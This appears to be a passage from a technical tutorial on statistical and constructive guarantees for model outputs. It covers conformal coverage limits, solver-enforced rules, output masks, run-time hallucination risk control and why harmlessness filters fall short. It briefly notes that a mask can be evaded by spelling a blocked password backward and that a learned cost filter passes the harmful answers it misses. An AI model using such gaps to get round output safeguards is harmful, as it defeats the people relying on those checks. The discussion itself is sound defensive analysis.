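Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully meet the stricter requirement without assumptions. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, suppose a method's ranges contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution and almost every input x. Then the ranges have infinite expected length at almost every x, except at individual values of x that have positive probability.

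The reason is that continuous measurements never repeat exactly, so no past patient matches the new one in every decimal place. The data therefore cannot rule out that patients like the new one respond completely differently. A method that has to work even then must allow for any outcome. It could report the whole number line 95 percent of the time and an empty range otherwise, but the doctor would learn nothing from this.

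Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require the rate only for groups that make up at least a fraction δ of patients. One simple way to meet this requirement is to lower the overall miss rate to αδ, because even if all the misses fell in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate would be at most α. With α = 5 percent and δ = 10 percent, every patient would get a 99.5 percent range.

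They proved that no method can do essentially better. If no exact input has positive probability, the average length of the ranges is at least

the smallest value, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

Here L(p) is the shortest average length that ranges could have while containing a fraction p of the true values, if we knew the distribution. At c = 1 the bound is L(1 − αδ), the length for the simple method. For normally distributed errors, 99.5 percent ranges are 43 percent wider than 95 percent ranges. Protecting every group of 0.1 percent would make the ranges about twice as wide as 95 percent ranges. The increase in width can be much larger when extreme outcomes are more common.

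The proof starts with the hardest 10% of cases, those whose outcomes the method is least likely to include in its ranges. These cases are selected partly by their outcomes, so they need not form a group of patients. But in a very long list of patients drawn from the true distribution, all with different measurements, each patient has one outcome, so the patients with hard outcomes do form a group.

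The method has to work for every distribution, including random draws from this list, so its ranges must include 95 percent of the hard outcomes on the list. If the list is long enough, a data set drawn from it almost never contains the same patient twice, so it looks just like data from the true distribution. The ranges must therefore also include 95 percent of the hard outcomes under the true distribution, which requires them to be very wide.

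Text prompts are discrete, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a prompt with positive probability. But most new prompts do not appear in any earlier data set, so the same difficulty arises in practice. Assumptions can reduce this difficulty. For example, if similar patients respond similarly, a method can approach the stated rate for each patient as the data grows.

### Coverage for groups

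The simplest compromise is to choose a few groups in advance and run conformal prediction separately in each. For 95 percent coverage, each group needs at least 19 patients for measuring errors. With fewer, the group's predicted range is infinite.

Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given one. Their method gives each patient a range wide enough for every sufficiently large group that includes them. It works well if the groups have simple shapes and there is plenty of data. If the groups are flexible enough to pick out almost any subset of the data, the ranges are again no better than the simple method's.

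Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, put these compromises into one formula. If m(x) is the miss rate for input x, a guarantee for almost every input is equivalent to

E[f(x) · (m(x) − α)] ≤ 0 for every function f ≥ 0.

The function f plays the same role as the multiplier function λ(x) for a per-instance constraint. Each compromise allows only some choices of f. If f must be constant, the formula gives the overall average. If f can be 1 inside a chosen group and 0 outside it, the formula gives a guarantee for that group. Gibbs and colleagues allow weighted sums of a fixed list of functions. Hore and Barber use a function centered on a randomly shifted copy of the new input.

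Lee and Ren average the miss rate over neighborhoods of similar inputs, then limit a norm of those averages. Their norm includes the whole miss rate, while the norms of violations used earlier include only the part above α. If the 2-norm is at most 5 percent, a random neighborhood has at most a 1 percent chance of a miss rate of 50 percent or more. Limiting the average to 5 percent would allow a chance of up to 10 percent. Their guarantee holds for any distribution and a finite sample, but low miss rates on some inputs can still offset high ones on others in the same neighborhood.

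### Rules that hold for every output

A designer who can write a rule as a formula may not need statistics. Suppose a model predicts ax + b, and the prediction must be positive for every x from 0 to 10. A straight line is lowest at one end of the range, so the rule holds for all of these infinitely many inputs exactly when b > 0 and 10a + b > 0.

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2021), in *SaDe*, automated this kind of reasoning with Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic conditions. The designer writes rules that must hold for all inputs, such as "if this measurement is above a, the prediction must be positive". Fitting each training example is optional, and the solver fits as many as it can.

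Solving the whole problem at once became too slow beyond a few dozen training examples, so SaDe works in small steps. At each step, it finds the direction in which the loss falls. The solver then searches a small box in that direction for parameters that satisfy every rule and fit a batch of examples as well as possible. If the solver finds no such parameters within five seconds, SaDe steps back and tries another batch.

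Every model that SaDe saves satisfies the rules on all inputs within a bounded range, including inputs it has never seen. By default, the bounds are the range of each input variable in the training data. Goyal and colleagues tested the method on linear models, which are far simpler than a neural network with billions of parameters.

### Masks that exclude invalid choices

Another approach leaves the model as it is and restricts its choices. In *CONSTRAINER*, Memon, Tian and colleagues (2026) train one neural network to solve many kinds of planning problems, including the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The network picks one item at a time. If the bag can hold 10 kilograms and already contains 7, a mask sets the probability of every item heavier than 3 kilograms to zero, so the network cannot overfill the bag, though it can still choose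 items poorly.

Without the mask, the network gave feasible solutions on 75.1 percent of knapsack instances. A version that did not receive the constraints as input did so on about 55 percent. Training therefore taught the network to satisfy the constraints most of the time, but the mask was necessary for the remaining quarter of instances.

A mask works only if the valid choices can be identified at each step and there is always a valid way to finish. This is easy for a knapsack problem because the network can stop at any point. It is harder for a power grid, where the settings are continuous and each affects the flow on many lines. For such problems, Memon and colleagues use a penalty in training instead. On a grid with 118 nodes, the predictions met all the limits in 89 to 99.5 percent of cases, depending on the task. On one task, a separate repair step raised the share from 96 to about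 100 percent and brought the cost closer to the optimum.

Language models can use masks to produce valid code or a fixed data format. The mask gives every invalid token a probability of exactly zero, so it can enforce a per-instance constraint that a model sampling from its full distribution cannot meet. But a mask enforces only the rules its designer wrote down. If it blocks a known password, the model could still spell the password backward or give hints.

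### Answering only when the risk is low enough

When validity is too complex for a mask, a system can measure the risk for each question before it answers. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* does this by sampling answers to the same question and having an automatic verifier mark each as valid or invalid. After n answers, it calculates the share that are invalid, plus or minus

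√(ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)).

If the upper end of this interval is at or below the risk limit, the system samples one more answer and returns it. The system declines to answer if the lower end is above the limit, or if it reaches a maximum number of samples without a decision.

The guarantee is a chance constraint for a single question, over the randomness in the model's answers. It does not certify the answer the user receives, which can still be invalid with a probability up to the limit. The guarantee also requires that answer to be independent of the earlier ones, which it may not be if the system reuses stored computations.

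The experiments set a loose limit of 40 percent on invalid answers, with at most 40 samples per question. The system answered all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, some of which asked about future events. It returned no invalid answers. The paper attributes this to the method's construction, but the construction allows up to 40 percent of answers to be invalid.

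The reported sample counts also conflict with the formula. Even if every answer is valid, the system needs 17 samples to accept a question, but the reported average for easy questions is 9.3. It needs at least 7 to reject one, but the reported average for hard questions is 6.1. The experiments therefore cannot have used the method exactly as described.

To certify a strict limit, such as a violation rate of at most 1 percent, the formula requires about 32,300 valid answers in a row to one question. The 3/n bound would require 300, but it applies only if the tester fixed that number in advance.

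### Why harmlessness is different

SaDe and output masks need a written rule that a computer can check. The run-time method needs a verifier that reliably detects violations. Weight limits and data formats meet these conditions. Harmfulness does not, because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do with the answer.

A filter can compute a learned cost model's score c(x, y) for each answer and block every answer that scores above zero. This guarantees that every answer that passes scores at most zero, but it guarantees harmlessness only if the cost model never gives a harmful answer a score of zero or less.

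Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the cost model recognizes 95 of them. The filter blocks those 95 and lets the other 5 through, and the constraint on c holds without exception.

A statistical test doesn't require a written rule, only a trustworthy judgment of each sampled case, so human ratings of the held-out answers could replace the cost model's scores. The guarantee would then apply to harm as the raters see it, but still only to its average or rate.

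A designer can enforce part of a requirement by construction and check the rest by statistical test. For the customer service agent described earlier, the payment software could reject every refund above $50, whatever the model writes. Whether a customer deserves a smaller refund is a matter of judgment, so the company would have to check a random sample of those decisions and estimate how often they are wrong.
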